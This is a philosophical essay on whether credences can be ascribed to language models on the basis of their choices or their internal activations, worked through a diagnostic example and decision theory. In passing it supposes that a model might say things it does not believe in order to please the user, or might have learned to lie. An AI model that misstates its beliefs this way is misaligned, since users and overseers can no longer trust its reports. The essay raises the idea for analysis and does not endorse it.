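# Choice behaviour and internal representations as grounds for ascribing degrees of belief to AI systems

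## Credences, choices and what can be observed in a language model

A credence, or degree of belief, is how confident an agent is that a proposition is true. People usually write it as a number from 0 (certain that the proposition is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Philosophers, statisticians and economists developed the concept with humans in mind. Researchers who test AI systems now apply it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and report that a model is 70% confident of an answer, or that it is overconfident. They disagree about what makes such a report true. On one view an agent's choices determine its credences, on another its internal states do, and on a third both are required.

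Suppose a doctor gives a language model the record of a 70-year-old man and asks how probable it is that he has chronic kidney disease. The model answers 30%. In a new conversation, the doctor gives it the same record, states how bad it would be to miss the disease and how bad it would be to test a healthy man, and asks whether to order a test. Given those harms, a 30% probability is high enough to justify the test, but the model advises against it. What is its credence that the man has kidney disease?

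The answers here are hypothetical, but in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) put questions of this kind to nine models, using patient data from a United States health survey. One of their sample patients is a 70-year-old man with no hypertension, no diabetes and a body mass index of 24.4.

### Credence, utility and the declined test

Utility is a measure of how good or bad an outcome is by the agent's own lights. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities it might bring, with each one weighted by the agent's credence in the state of the world that would bring it:

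$$EU(a) = \sum_{s} P(s)\,u(a,s)$$

Here $a$ is an option, $s$ a possible state of the world, $P(s)$ the credence in that state and $u(a,s)$ the utility of taking the option in that state. Under standard decision theory, a rational agent must take the option with the highest expected utility.

Suppose the penalty is 1 point for a needless test, 4 points for a missed case and 0 for a correct decision. With a credence of 0.3 that the man has the disease, the expected penalty is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points for leaving him untested and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 points for testing him, so testing is better. More generally, if a missed case is $r$ times as bad as a needless test, testing is better whenever the credence exceeds $1/(r+1)$. Smolin and Wilder set $r$ at 2, 4, 9 and 19, which puts the thresholds at 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

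The refusal at $r = 4$ is therefore consistent with an agent whose credence is below 20%. If the same model recommends the test at $r = 9$, its choices imply a credence between 10% and 20%, well below the 30% it reported.

That inference assumes that the model weighs the two errors as the prompt tells it to, which it may not. If it treats a missed case as only twice as bad as a needless test, its threshold is 33.3%, and the refusal is consistent with a credence of 30%. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) makes the general point about medical diagnosis that different losses can rationalise the same choice, given different subjective probabilities. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, consider a medical model that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. It may be overconfident in its diagnosis, or it may count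 the questions as a burden on the patient, and a developer would repair these two faults differently.

How a question is framed can also matter. Smolin and Wilder consider a model that gives an event a 60% probability but rejects a bet on it at 2:1 odds, even though the bet has a clearly positive expected payoff. They leave open whether this is incoherence or an aversion to risk that appears when the prompt mentions betting.

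A model can produce a number when asked for one without that number having any bearing on its other outputs, and the 30% may be such a number. Yamin and colleagues therefore distinguish the elicited probability, which is the number a model gives when asked how likely something is, from the subjective probability, which would be its credence.

A credence also differs from a belief about chances. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish believing with 99% credence that Paris is in France from believing that there is a 99% chance that Paris is in France. The first is a strong belief about Paris, and the second is a belief about a probability, which one might hold firmly or weakly. Likewise, the model's "30%" could be a statement about how often men with such records have the disease, and it may or may not also express 30% confidence that this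 man has it.

### Two disputes that are easily run together

One dispute is over whether degrees of belief are fundamentally numerical. Suppose a second patient is a woman with diabetes. The model might be more confident that she has kidney disease than that the man does, or equally confident of both. Philosophers call this comparative confidence, and it involves no numbers. Comparativism is the view that numerical credences reduce to such comparisons. On this view, an agent believes a proposition to degree 0.3 because of where it ranks among all the others in the agent's ordering of confidence, and the number is a convenient way to record that position. Critics reply that an ordering may not capture the information in "much more confident" and "twice as confident".

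The other dispute is about choice, and it arises whether confidence is numerical or only comparative. Keeling and Street's *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) sets out the two traditional positions. Behaviourists about credence hold that credences are formal constructs which a theorist derives from an agent's choices. They draw on the statistician Leonard Savage, who proved that if an agent's preferences among options meet certain axioms, a theorist can describe the agent as maximising expected utility with exactly one set of credences. For a behaviourist, having those credences is simply being describable in that way. Mentalists hold that credences are real internal states which, together with utilities, help to cause the choices.

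Interpretationism is closely related to behaviourism. In the version Smolin and Wilder take from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. This standard is less strict than Savage's axioms because "well enough" allows for mistakes. It is also a claim about what the system really believes, whereas a behaviourist may treat a credence as just a device for keeping track of choices. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs*, applied interpretationism to a puzzle about names. Language models sometimes introduce new names for new things, which is hard to explain if they merely pass on meanings from human texts, and much easier to explain if they have beliefs, desires and intentions. *Superficial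 Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) adopts a similar view, superficialism, on which belief depends on stable patterns in outward behaviour and related dispositions, whatever the underlying architecture.

A comparativist can be either a mentalist or a behaviourist, so an argument that numerical degrees of belief reduce to comparative ones does not settle the dispute about choice. Stefánsson (2016), in *What Is ‘Real’ in Probabilism?*, denies that numerical degrees of belief are psychologically real, but holds that comparative beliefs are both real and primitive. If they are primitive, they are not constructed from choices, and they could be inner states that cause choices. A behaviourist comparativist can instead say that being more confident of the woman's disease than of the man's just is preferring a prize that depends on hers to the same prize depending on his.

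Keeling and Street argue that AI researchers mean confidence in the mentalist sense when they ascribe it to a model. The researchers they discuss cite self-reports and the frequency of answers as evidence, whereas a behaviourist would cite consistent choices. Those researchers also want the ascriptions to give insight into how the model processes a question, which a construct with no causal role could not do. And they worry that a model might report well-calibrated probabilities by imitating a well-calibrated person, which makes sense only if the model's confidence could be something other than what it reports. This is a good argument about the literature up to 2024, but it fits some later work less well. Smolin and Wilder, for example, infer a degree of belief from a model's outputs, test how well it predicts other outputs, and decline to settle what belief requires. Even where the argument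 holds, it shows only what researchers mean, and they might all be mistaken.

### Constituting a credence and giving evidence of one

The word "ground" is ambiguous. To say that choices are grounds for ascribing a credence may mean that the credence consists in those choices, or only that the choices are evidence that the system has the credence. Similarly, a blood test can provide evidence of kidney disease, but the disease consists in the condition of the kidneys.

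A behaviourist counts the declined test as part of the pattern that constitutes the model's credence, whereas a mentalist treats it as an effect of the credence, and an ambiguous one because it also depends on the model's utilities. Both can run the same experiment. A behaviourist may also study a model's internals because they help to predict its choices, without supposing that its credences consist in them. Researchers' methods therefore do not show which view they hold.

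Much confusion comes from answering a question about what belief consists in with a remark about the evidence for it, or the reverse. *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), a dialogue published on a statistics blog, contains an example. The speaker describes a model's "beliefs", and an audience member objects that people can believe things, whereas models are just patterns of activation. This objection concerns what belief consists in. The speaker has just answered an earlier version of it by saying that human beliefs are also unstable and shift with the method of asking, and that what people report does not necessarily explain what they decide. These points concern the evidence for beliefs, so a listener could accept them all and still deny that the model has any beliefs.

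The distinction also helps classify recent arguments. Yamin and colleagues test whether a model's decisions fit its elicited probabilities. They make a modest claim about evidence, that passing the test is closer to failing to refute the reported probabilities than to proving that the model holds the belief. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods which map a model's internal features onto beliefs and desires are too fragile for researchers' purposes. This criticism also concerns evidence, so someone could accept it and still think that beliefs are internal states. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, instead ask what having a mind involves, and examine internal representations and dispositions to act as two parts of that question.

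### From text to next-token probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary will come next.

As Keeling and Street describe it, the model first replaces each token with an identifying number and then with a vector, a long list of numbers that places the token in a space near words used in similar ways. The vectors then pass through a stack of processing blocks, each of which revises the vector at every position using other tokens in the sequence. The vector for "disease" in the doctor's prompt, for example, comes to reflect the patient's age and the question at the end. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. Its parameters, by contrast, are numbers set during training that stay the same from one prompt to the next.

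After the last block the network computes a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

In this formula $x_k$ is the logit of token $k$, and $T$ is the temperature, which the user sets. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, "Yes" and "No", with logits that give "Yes" a probability of 0.30 at $T = 1$. Changing $T$ affects only the last step of the computation, so the same logits give "Yes" a probability of about 0.16 at $T = 0.5$ and about 0.40 at $T = 2$.

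To write text, the program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again, so the same question can receive different answers. When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the probabilities at the moment of answering therefore depend on the reasoning it happened to write.

In the first stage of training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that it predicts the next token in a large body of text. Chatbot makers then train the model further, often by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Hofweber and colleagues stress that this second stage changes the nature of the model's probabilities. They begin as estimates of how existing text continues, and further training shifts them towards whatever earns the reward, which may include being truthful, helpful or concise.

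### What an observer can record

Someone who wants to know how confident a model is of the man's kidney disease can record five things.

1. Next-token probabilities. The observer asks whether the man has the disease and reads off the probability that the model gives to "Yes". This requires access to the output probabilities, which an outsider may not have.
2. The frequency of answers over repeated sampling. The observer asks the same question 100 times and counts. Thirty answers of "Yes" would suggest a figure of 30%.
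3. Elicited probabilities. The observer asks for a number. The model produces it by the same random draw as any other text, so it may write 30% on one occasion and 20% on the next.
4. Choices. The observer describes options and stakes, asks for a decision and then varies the stakes to see where the decision changes. The options may be medical, as above, or they may be bets, including bets matched against lotteries with known chances.
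5. Activations. The observer records the network's internal numbers while it processes the patient's record, and usually applies a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from them.

These records are not independent, because the activations determine the next-token probabilities, and the program samples all the text from those probabilities. When the answer is a single token sampled at a temperature of 1 without further restrictions, the frequency of "Yes" over many trials approaches its next-token probability.

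*From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) uses this connection. It defines "model belief" as the model's probabilities over the available options at the token where the choice falls, and proves that estimates from these probabilities and from sampled choices agree in the long run. In its test of price sensitivity, sampled choices needed roughly 20 times as many runs to reach the same accuracy as the probabilities did. The name "model belief" is unfortunate, because a 30% probability of choosing a product describes how likely the model is to choose it, not a degree of confidence that anything is true. The paper itself refers to an internal preference distribution.

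The fourth record also calls for caution, because a language model's choice is normally text, such as "Decline the bet", and the stakes are usually only described in the prompt. Economists can pay the people they study, but Yamin and colleagues note that it is difficult to give a model a credible incentive in a simulation, and hard to justify assuming that it has any particular utilities. They therefore design their tests so that they don't need that assumption.

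### Words and propositions

The first record does not make the others unnecessary, because the network's probabilities cannot simply be read as credences. They attach to tokens, whereas credences attach to propositions, which are what sentences express and can be true or false. For example, a model asked to complete the nursery rhyme in which the cow jumped over something will give "moon" a probability near 1, but it would be absurd to conclude that the model is nearly certain a cow once jumped over the moon.

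Asking directly about the proposition removes that absurdity, but it is still not obvious which probability, if any, is the model's credence. Suppose that after "Is it the case that this man has kidney disease?" a model assigns probability 0.15 to "Yes", 0.09 to other ways of agreeing, 0.56 to ways of disagreeing, and 0.20 to openings such as "As an AI language model" that do neither. The probability of "Yes" and the total probability of agreement, 0.24, both fall when the model becomes more inclined to avoid the question, even if nothing else about it changes.

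Hofweber and colleagues propose to divide the probability of assent by the combined probability of assent and dissent:

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Here $as(p)$ is the total probability of the ways of assenting to $p$, and $ds(p)$ is the total for the ways of dissenting. In the example this gives 0.24/0.80 = 0.30, regardless of the share of probability that goes to evasions. The formula is a substantive proposal about how to get from words to propositions, and Keeling and Street reject one of the same form. Hofweber and colleagues confine it to what they call revealed belief, because it depends on how the model responds to questions. Applied to a model that has learned to lie, it would measure how strongly the model tends to say yes, regardless of what the model believed.

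## The case for reading credences from choice

A driver who tells her passengers that a bridge is safe, and then goes ten miles out of her way to avoid it, probably doubts that it is safe. Her route is better evidence than her words because she gives up time to take the detour and gives up nothing to reassure them. Mentalists can accept this, but behaviourists also hold that her confidence consists in her choices, including those she would make if her options were different. Mentalists can therefore use the methods described below to measure degrees of belief, while behaviourists can use them to define what degrees of belief are.

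### The same prize on two propositions

Savage's definition of comparative confidence needs only one prize. Suppose a researcher lets an agent pick one of two patients, a woman with diabetes or a 70-year-old man, and will pay the agent £100 if that patient turns out to have kidney disease. If the agent prefers to pick the woman, it is more confident that she has the disease than that he does. For Savage, being more confident consists in having that preference. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti had earlier explained such comparisons similarly, by an agent's willingness to bet.

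When a model advises against testing the man, an observer cannot tell whether its credence is low or whether it thinks a missed case is not so bad. Offering the same prize on both sides removes this ambiguity, because £100 is worth the same to the agent whichever patient it depends on. The observer has to assume only that the agent wants the money and that the patients' health does not change what the money is worth to it.

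Choices of this kind produce an ordering of propositions. Elliott, in *‘Ramseyfying’ Probabilistic Comparativism*, asks how to get numbers from such an ordering, given that states of confidence "don't come with little numbers attached". Some comparativists answer that an ordering that meets certain strong conditions determines the numbers. Another long-standing answer uses preferences, and its simplest version compares the agent's confidence with known chances.

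Let $P$ be the proposition that the man has kidney disease. The researcher offers the agent either £100 if $P$ is true or a lottery ticket with a 60% chance of £100, and the agent takes the prize that depends on $P$. The researcher then raises the ticket's chance to 70%, and the agent takes the ticket. The agent's credence in $P$ therefore lies between 0.6 and 0.7. If the agent also prefers a 65% ticket to the prize on $P$, its credence lies between 0.6 and 0.65, and the next ticket to offer has a chance of 62.5%. Each question halves the interval, so seven questions after the first two reduce its width from 0.1 to less than 0.001.

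The arithmetic behind this is short. If $c$ is the agent's credence in $P$ and $q$ is the ticket's chance, the expected utility of the prize on $P$ exceeds that of the ticket by

$$(c - q)\,\big(u(\text{prize}) - u(\text{nothing})\big)$$

The second factor is positive for any agent that wants the prize, so its choice depends only on whether $c$ is greater than $q$. The researcher doesn't need to know how much the agent wants the prize.

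In practice, nobody's preferences are precise to three decimal places. A person asked to choose between a prize if $P$ is true and a 63.1% chance of the same prize will probably have no clear preference, and a language model may choose differently each time it is asked. A behaviourist can accept this by saying that if the agent's choices don't narrow its credence beyond the range 0.62 to 0.65, the credence itself is no more precise than that.

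An observer can also narrow down an agent's credence by varying the odds of a bet. An agent that risks an amount $L$ to win an amount $W$ expects to gain on average if its credence that it will win exceeds $L/(L+W)$. At odds of 2:1, where it risks £100 to win £200, the threshold is one third, and at even odds it is one half. An agent that accepts the bet at 2:1 and refuses it at even odds has a credence between one third and one half, and a bet at 7:5, with a threshold of 5/12, halves that interval. Smolin and Wilder used this equivalence between odds and thresholds in their prompts. They told a model to act if the probability was above 33%, told it that a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or described acting as a bet at 2:1 odds. An agent that maximises expected utility would treat these as the same problem.

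Unlike lottery tickets, odds involve more than one amount of money. If winning £200 is only one and a half times as good for the agent as losing £100 is bad, its threshold for accepting a bet at 2:1 is 40% rather than 33%, and the observer will underestimate its credence. The lottery method avoids this problem but assumes that the agent is 65% confident of winning with a 65% ticket. That is reasonable for someone drawing a ball from an urn, but it is awkward for a behaviourist who wants to *define* credence, because the definition of one credence now relies on another.

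### Ramsey's method

In his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had already shown how to avoid both difficulties. His method derives utilities and credences together from preferences alone.

It begins with a proposition that the agent does not care about for its own sake, such as the proposition that an odd number of cars will cross a certain bridge today. Ramsey called a proposition of this kind ethically neutral, although the idea has nothing to do with morality. Call it $N$. The observer offers the agent two gambles. One pays £100 if $N$ is true and nothing if it is false, and the other pays nothing if $N$ is true and £100 if it is false. Suppose the agent wants the money but is indifferent between the gambles. If $c$ is its credence in $N$, indifference means that

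$$c\,u(100) + (1-c)\,u(0) = c\,u(0) + (1-c)\,u(100)$$

which can hold only if $c$ is one half. The observer has found a credence without mentioning any chances.

The observer can now use $N$ to build a scale of utility, assigning utility 0 to £0 and utility 1 to £100. A gamble that pays £100 if $N$ and nothing otherwise then has an expected utility of 0.5. If the agent is indifferent between this gamble and a certain £40, £40 also has a utility of 0.5. A gamble that pays £40 if $N$ and nothing otherwise has an expected utility of 0.25, so if the agent is indifferent between it and a certain £17, £17 has a utility of 0.25. The observer can keep dividing the scale for as long as the agent's preferences remain definite.

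The observer now returns to the man's kidneys and asks what certain sum the agent values as much as £100 if he has the disease and nothing if he does not. If the answer is £17, the agent's credence is 0.25. In general, where $B$ is the certain outcome, $A$ the outcome if $P$ is true and $C$ the outcome if it is false,

$$c(P) = \frac{u(B) - u(C)}{u(A) - u(C)}$$

Someone who read the credence directly from the money would have got 0.17 and mistaken the agent's declining interest in extra pounds for doubt about the diagnosis.

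The method works only if the agent's preferences are consistent. If the agent is indifferent between the two gambles on $N$ when the prize is £100 but not when it is £40, no single credence in $N$ explains both responses. The observer also has to assume that the agent weighs outcomes by expected utility, because an agent that dislikes gambling would accept a low certain sum for that reason, not because its credence is low. But given enough choices of the right kind from a consistent enough agent, the observer can work out both what the agent believes and what it wants. Ramsey thereby answered the complaint, often made about behaviourism, that choices are useless as evidence of belief until we know what the agent wants.

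### Belief as part of the best prediction

Few people are as consistent as Ramsey's agent has to be. This is one reason why most philosophers who now defend a choice-based view of AI systems are interpretationists, whose standard allows for mistakes. In *What Does ChatGPT Want?*, Goldstein and Lederman apply interpretationism to chatbots. Goldstein and Levinstein set out the reasoning behind it, which starts from the idea that we ascribe beliefs and desires to explain behaviour. A system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to promote those goals. Neither can be ascribed without the other, so an observer has to infer both from the same behaviour. As Lederman and Mahowald understand the view, it requires patterns in a system's behaviour as a whole but no particular kind of internal state.

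Interpretationism is a claim about what belief consists in, and ordinary practice gives it limited support. People ascribed beliefs to one another for thousands of years before anyone had heard of neurons. If we learned that two colleagues' brains store the date of a meeting in different ways, we would not conclude that only one of them believed it was on Tuesday. These examples show that we can recognise belief without knowing anything about the mechanism behind it, but we may have been assuming all along that some suitable mechanism was there.

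The view also has practical advantages for AI researchers. Companies often keep the internals of their best models private, but outsiders can still vary the stakes in a prompt and see what the model does. The same test applies to systems built in entirely different ways, because it doesn't depend on layers, vectors or anything else that the next design might lack. It also makes ascriptions of belief testable. If I say that a model is 30% confident that the man has kidney disease, I commit myself to predictions about which tests it will recommend and which bets it will decline, and anyone can check them.

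Goldstein and Levinstein consider the objection that language models do not act in the required sense, since a pure language model only produces text, or probabilities for text. They reply that this objection is fragile, because Google's PaLM-E, a 2023 system that joins a language model to a robot arm, can find a bag of crisps on a counter and pick it up. They add that text is itself a rich enough medium for action, because we would readily ascribe beliefs to a person who did everything by writing.

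They support this with experiments by Mei and colleagues from 2024, in which versions of ChatGPT played economic games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the division. If the other player rejects it, neither gets anything. An older version of ChatGPT made higher offers as the proposer when it had previously played the responder. This is suggestive, but the experiment doesn't show why the offers rose. Playing the responder may have changed the model's beliefs about which offers people accept, or it may have made the model more generous, or the model may just have produced text consistent with what came before.

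Coding agents give the interpretationist better material. They are language models that use files, programs and the web to carry out long programming tasks. An agent writes a plan, edits several files, runs the tests and changes its approach when a test fails. It is hard to describe this without saying that the agent thought the fault was in one file and then found that it was in another. Such behaviour can also reveal degrees of belief. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for running a full set of tests and 10 points for releasing faulty code. If the tests would catch any fault, it should run them only when it is more than 10% confident that there is one. An observer could measure the agent's credence by changing the two penalties and watching when it stopped running the tests, roughly as the doctor could measure a model's credence about the man.

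Goldstein and Levinstein are nevertheless cautious about these agents. A user's prompt supplies the agent's goals, so the desires that an interpretationist ascribes to it may just repeat its instructions. Goldstein and Levinstein also describe most agents as starting every session with no memory of the last one. The agents' dispositions come from several sources, including further training, the developer's standing instructions and the user's request, and these may not add up to a coherent set of desires. I think the first of these problems is the least worrying for someone who wants to infer *credences*. An employee who does whatever her manager asks still has opinions about how to do it, and those opinions are easier to infer when her goals are known.

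Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as a more serious threat. Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change a model's behaviour, and a system whose choices shift with the phrasing does not seem to pursue a goal based on a settled view of the world. One reply is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Another is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the varied behaviour, and that the model sometimes says things it does not believe. The second reply is risky for the interpretationist, because an observer who may explain any awkward answer as a lie can fit some set of beliefs to almost any behaviour, and beliefs ascribed this way predict very little. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models have stable dispositions and ask for more experiments.

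### What a competent agent's choices contain

Interpretationists start by assuming that a system is roughly rational. Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) instead assume that it is competent. In *General agents contain world models*, they prove that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, an observer can recover a predictive model of its environment from the agent's choices alone.

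The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which state it is in. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the environment moves to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $p$. The agent has at least two actions and can eventually get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of things to bring about, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The agent's policy is a deterministic rule that takes the goal and the history so far and returns an action. Richens and colleagues call the agent competent to depth $n$, with failure rate $\delta$, if its chance of achieving each goal up to that depth is at least $1-\delta$ times the best chance any policy could have.

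Suppose a stiff door opens 30% of the times a robot pushes it. An observer who does not know this figure can find it by giving the robot an either-or goal. The robot must try the door ten times. To succeed, it must either start with one specified action and then have the door open at most $k$ times, or start with a different action and then have the door open more than $k$ times. Its first action shows which alternative it has chosen. The observer repeats the test with increasing values of $k$.

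At $k=2$ the door has a 38% chance of opening at most twice and a 62% chance of opening more often, so the best policy chooses "more than two". At $k=3$ the chance of at most three openings is 65%, so the best policy chooses "at most three". The observer sees the switch at 3 and estimates the probability as 3/10. A less competent robot might switch at a slightly different point. With a failure rate of 0.4 it could choose "at most two" at $k=2$, because 38% is just over six tenths of 62%, and the observer would then estimate 2/10. It could not choose "at most one" at $k=1$, because that choice would have a 15% chance of success and the alternative 85%.

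For a goal depth of $n$, the gap between the observer's estimate $\hat{p}$ and the true probability $p$ is limited by

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p\,(1-p)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}$$

Ten attempts at the door correspond to a depth of 21, since each attempt takes two steps and the initial action takes one. With a failure rate of 0.4, the bound is about 0.19 for ten attempts and about 0.06 for a hundred. Even an agent that fails most of the time must therefore have learned an accurate model if it keeps to its failure rate on long enough goals. The bound is less demanding for rare events, where a small absolute error can be large relative to the probability, so a competent agent may still know little about them.

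Richens and colleagues also tested the procedure where the theorem's assumption fails. They trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth they tried, the agents failed completely at some goals, which makes the bound useless. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

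The result depends on the goals extending past the agent's first action. A second theorem in the same work shows that even a perfect agent reveals nothing about the probabilities if it cares only about what happens immediately after that action. If one button opens a door 90% of the time and another 20% of the time, the agent presses the better button, and it would do the same if the figures were 60% and 50%. The lottery method can extract a credence from single choices because it supplies the observer with tickets of known chance to compare the proposition with. In the robot's case, the repeated attempts provide the comparison, and the number $k$ takes the place of the ticket.

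The proof shows that the robot's policy contains information about the 30%, which is a fact about the door. It does not show that the robot is 30% confident of anything, so the theorem does not recover credences. Richens and colleagues say that they aim to recover the true dynamics of the environment, not the agent's subjective model, and that they make no deeper claims about what the agent knows. They contrast this with Savage's approach, which may assign beliefs and utilities to an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing.

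They do offer a variant that comes closer to credence. If the observer assumes that the agent has a model of its own and chooses nearly optimally according to that model, the same procedure recovers the agent's model, whether or not it is accurate. This requires much weaker assumptions about rationality than Savage's theorem does. But it assumes that there is a subjective model to recover, which a sceptic about AI belief would deny, so an observer can use it to learn what an agent's model contains but not whether the agent has one.

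The restriction to fully observed environments matters even more for the doctor's question, which asks for a credence because the model cannot observe the man's kidneys to see whether he has the disease. The procedure can also miss knowledge that an agent has. An agent with an excellent model of its surroundings may plan badly and fail at its goals, and Richens and colleagues accept that a probe of its activations might find knowledge that is not evident from its choices.

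### The monk who wants nothing

Every method so far requires an agent that prefers some outcomes to others. The philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek object that credences do not require preferences. They imagine a Zen monk who looks at the clouds and is fairly confident that it will rain, but does not mind whether it rains, whether he gets wet or whether anyone gives him £100.

These methods fail for an agent who is indifferent between all outcomes. He is indifferent between a prize if it rains and the same prize if pigs fly, so the same-prize definition implies that he is as confident of flying pigs as of rain. In the lottery method, the prize and nothing have the same utility for him, so he is indifferent whatever the ticket's chance of winning, and no particular chance can be identified as his credence. Ramsey's method cannot begin, because it needs two outcomes that the agent values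 differently.

A behaviourist might deny that the monk is possible. If he moves out of the rain, or warns a visitor about it, then he has preferences. If he does neither, nor anything similar, the behaviourist can fairly ask why anyone should think he expects rain. But this reply only addresses the evidence for the monk's credence. Eriksson and Hájek's objection is about what credence is, and the monk might be quite sure of the rain without showing any outward sign of it.

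Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, defends the idea that the connection between degrees of belief and preferences is key to both what degrees of belief are and how we measure them. He complains that philosophers now often dismiss this idea out of hand as behaviourism or as a denial that credences are real. He starts from Ramsey's remark that the degree of a belief is "a causal property of it", roughly how far we are prepared to act on it. A thing can have a causal property without ever producing the effect. A glass in a padded box is fragile even if nothing ever breaks it. Similarly, a Zen monk's confidence that it will rain may be a state that would lead him to take an umbrella if he minded getting wet.

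On this reading, preferences still explain what a credence is, and the monk is no longer a counterexample, but his actual choices no longer determine his credences. Asking what he would choose if he had preferences is not enough either, because whatever gave him preferences might also change his opinions about the weather. The defender has to say that the monk is already in the relevant state, and that this kind of state guides choice in agents who want things, most of which a mentalist could accept.

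A language model that has learned only to predict text looks rather like the monk, because nothing in its behaviour suggests that it wants one token to appear rather than another. If a prompt contains a character who likes to gamble, the model will continue with bold bets, and if the character is timid, it will continue with refusals. These preferences belong to the characters, since the model will produce either kind as readily.

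However, the text predictor resembles the monk only in lacking preferences. Eriksson and Hájek stipulate that the monk has credences about rain. It is disputed whether a text predictor has such credences, as opposed to probabilities for the word "rain", so a behaviourist can consistently say that it has neither preferences nor credences. A critic who wants to use it as a real-life example of the monk must first show that it has credences, and cannot do so from its choices.

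The behaviourist's answer is harder to accept once the text predictor is trained further. Suppose a company trains it to help doctors, and the resulting assistant's recommendations about tests vary with the stakes just as a credence of 0.3 would predict. Suppose also that the network state guiding these recommendations already tracked the patient's risk in order to predict medical records, and the new training only connected it to advice. It would then be odd to say that the credence began with the advice. Elliott's starting point allows a more natural description, in which the state was already fit to guide choice even though the predictor made no choices. An investigator would therefore have to look for the state in the predictor's activations.

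## The case for reading credences from internal states

The main argument for mentalism is that credences explain choices, so a credence must be something other than the choices it explains. Suppose the doctor asks why the model advised against testing the 70-year-old man, and a researcher answers that the model was only 15% confident that he had kidney disease. This seems to identify something that, together with the stated harms, led to the advice. But if a credence of 15% is just a pattern of choices that includes this one, the doctor learns little more from the answer than that the model tends to give such advice. Similarly, a mechanic explains little by saying that a car fails to start on cold mornings because it is a poor cold starter. A weak battery would explain the failure because it is distinct from the failure.

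Behaviourists can reasonably reply that fitting an event into a pattern can be informative, and that a credence inferred from the model's bets may predict its advice about tests. We also often explain events by dispositions, as when we say that a glass broke because it was fragile. The mentalist can accept this and ask why the pattern holds. Something inside the model makes its bets agree with its advice, and that is a better candidate than the pattern for the cause of its next choice. This seems right, but a behaviourist can agree that an internal state causes the choices and still use "credence" for the pattern. The argument is strongest against the view that credences are only a device for keeping track of choices, since such a device causes nothing.

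Mentalists also point out that two systems may make the same choices for different reasons. Suppose two models give the same advice about every patient the doctor mentions. One estimates each patient's risk from the record and compares it with the threshold that the harms imply. The other has memorised which prompts call for a test. Describing the memorising model as 15% confident about the man would be misleading, because nothing in it corresponds to how likely the disease is. If the doctor adds a new blood result, the estimating model will probably revise its advice sensibly, but the memorising model's response is unpredictable.

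A behaviourist will answer that the two models would then make different choices, so they have different credences by her standard too. The mentalist can then imagine a memorised list that covers every prompt a doctor could type. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine of this kind in 1981 to argue that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour. Nobody could build it because there are far too many possible prompts, so varied and consistent choices are still good evidence of an internal estimate. But the example is a reason to deny that the estimate consists in the choices, although it won't persuade anyone willing to ascribe credences to the list.

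### Propositional interpretability

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, sets out a research programme for finding such states. Interpretability research explains what AI systems do in terms that people can understand. Much of it looks for representations of concepts, such as a pattern of activity that appears when a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. Chalmers argues that researchers also need to find a system's attitudes to propositions. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even when the proposition is known, the system may believe it, want it to be true or merely suppose it. Chalmers counts credence, "the numerical counterpart of belief", among these attitudes.

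He proposes thought logging as a concrete goal. A thought log would list a system's most important attitudes as they occur. In his example, a chess program has the goal of winning, judges with a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, adopts the goal of making that move, and makes it. The mentalist wants this kind of explanation because the credence of 0.8 comes before the move and helps cause it.

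The programme grew out of an older philosophical problem of how to work out a stranger's beliefs and desires from scratch. In 1973 Donald Davidson allowed the interpreter to use only facts about behaviour. A year later David Lewis allowed every physical fact about the person, and asked for the degree of each belief and desire as well as its content. Chalmers adapts Lewis's version to computers, allowing the interpreter to use a network's structure, parameters, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with relevant facts about its surroundings. Lewis did not expect anyone to carry out his task, since nobody has complete knowledge of a person's brain. Researchers can have almost all of the computational facts about a neural network, but they face the difficulty of inferring beliefs and desires from them.

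Reading credences from internal states requires some account of what makes a state represent one thing and not another. According to Chalmers, most theories appeal to information, to use, or to both. A state carries information about kidney disease if it varies with whether patients have the disease, and the system uses it in the relevant way if it then affects advice about the disease. He notes that few people think either condition is enough for a complete theory. Behaviour therefore still matters in his programme, as one of the effects that help determine what a state represents.

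Chalmers also defends explaining a system's actions by its attitudes, rather than describing only its algorithm. He concedes that the algorithmic description may give better predictions, but argues that people may be unable to follow it, and that it may miss generalisations and fail to explain why the system acted. This is a good reason to ascribe credences, but it doesn't favour mentalism in particular, because a behaviourist could give the same reason.

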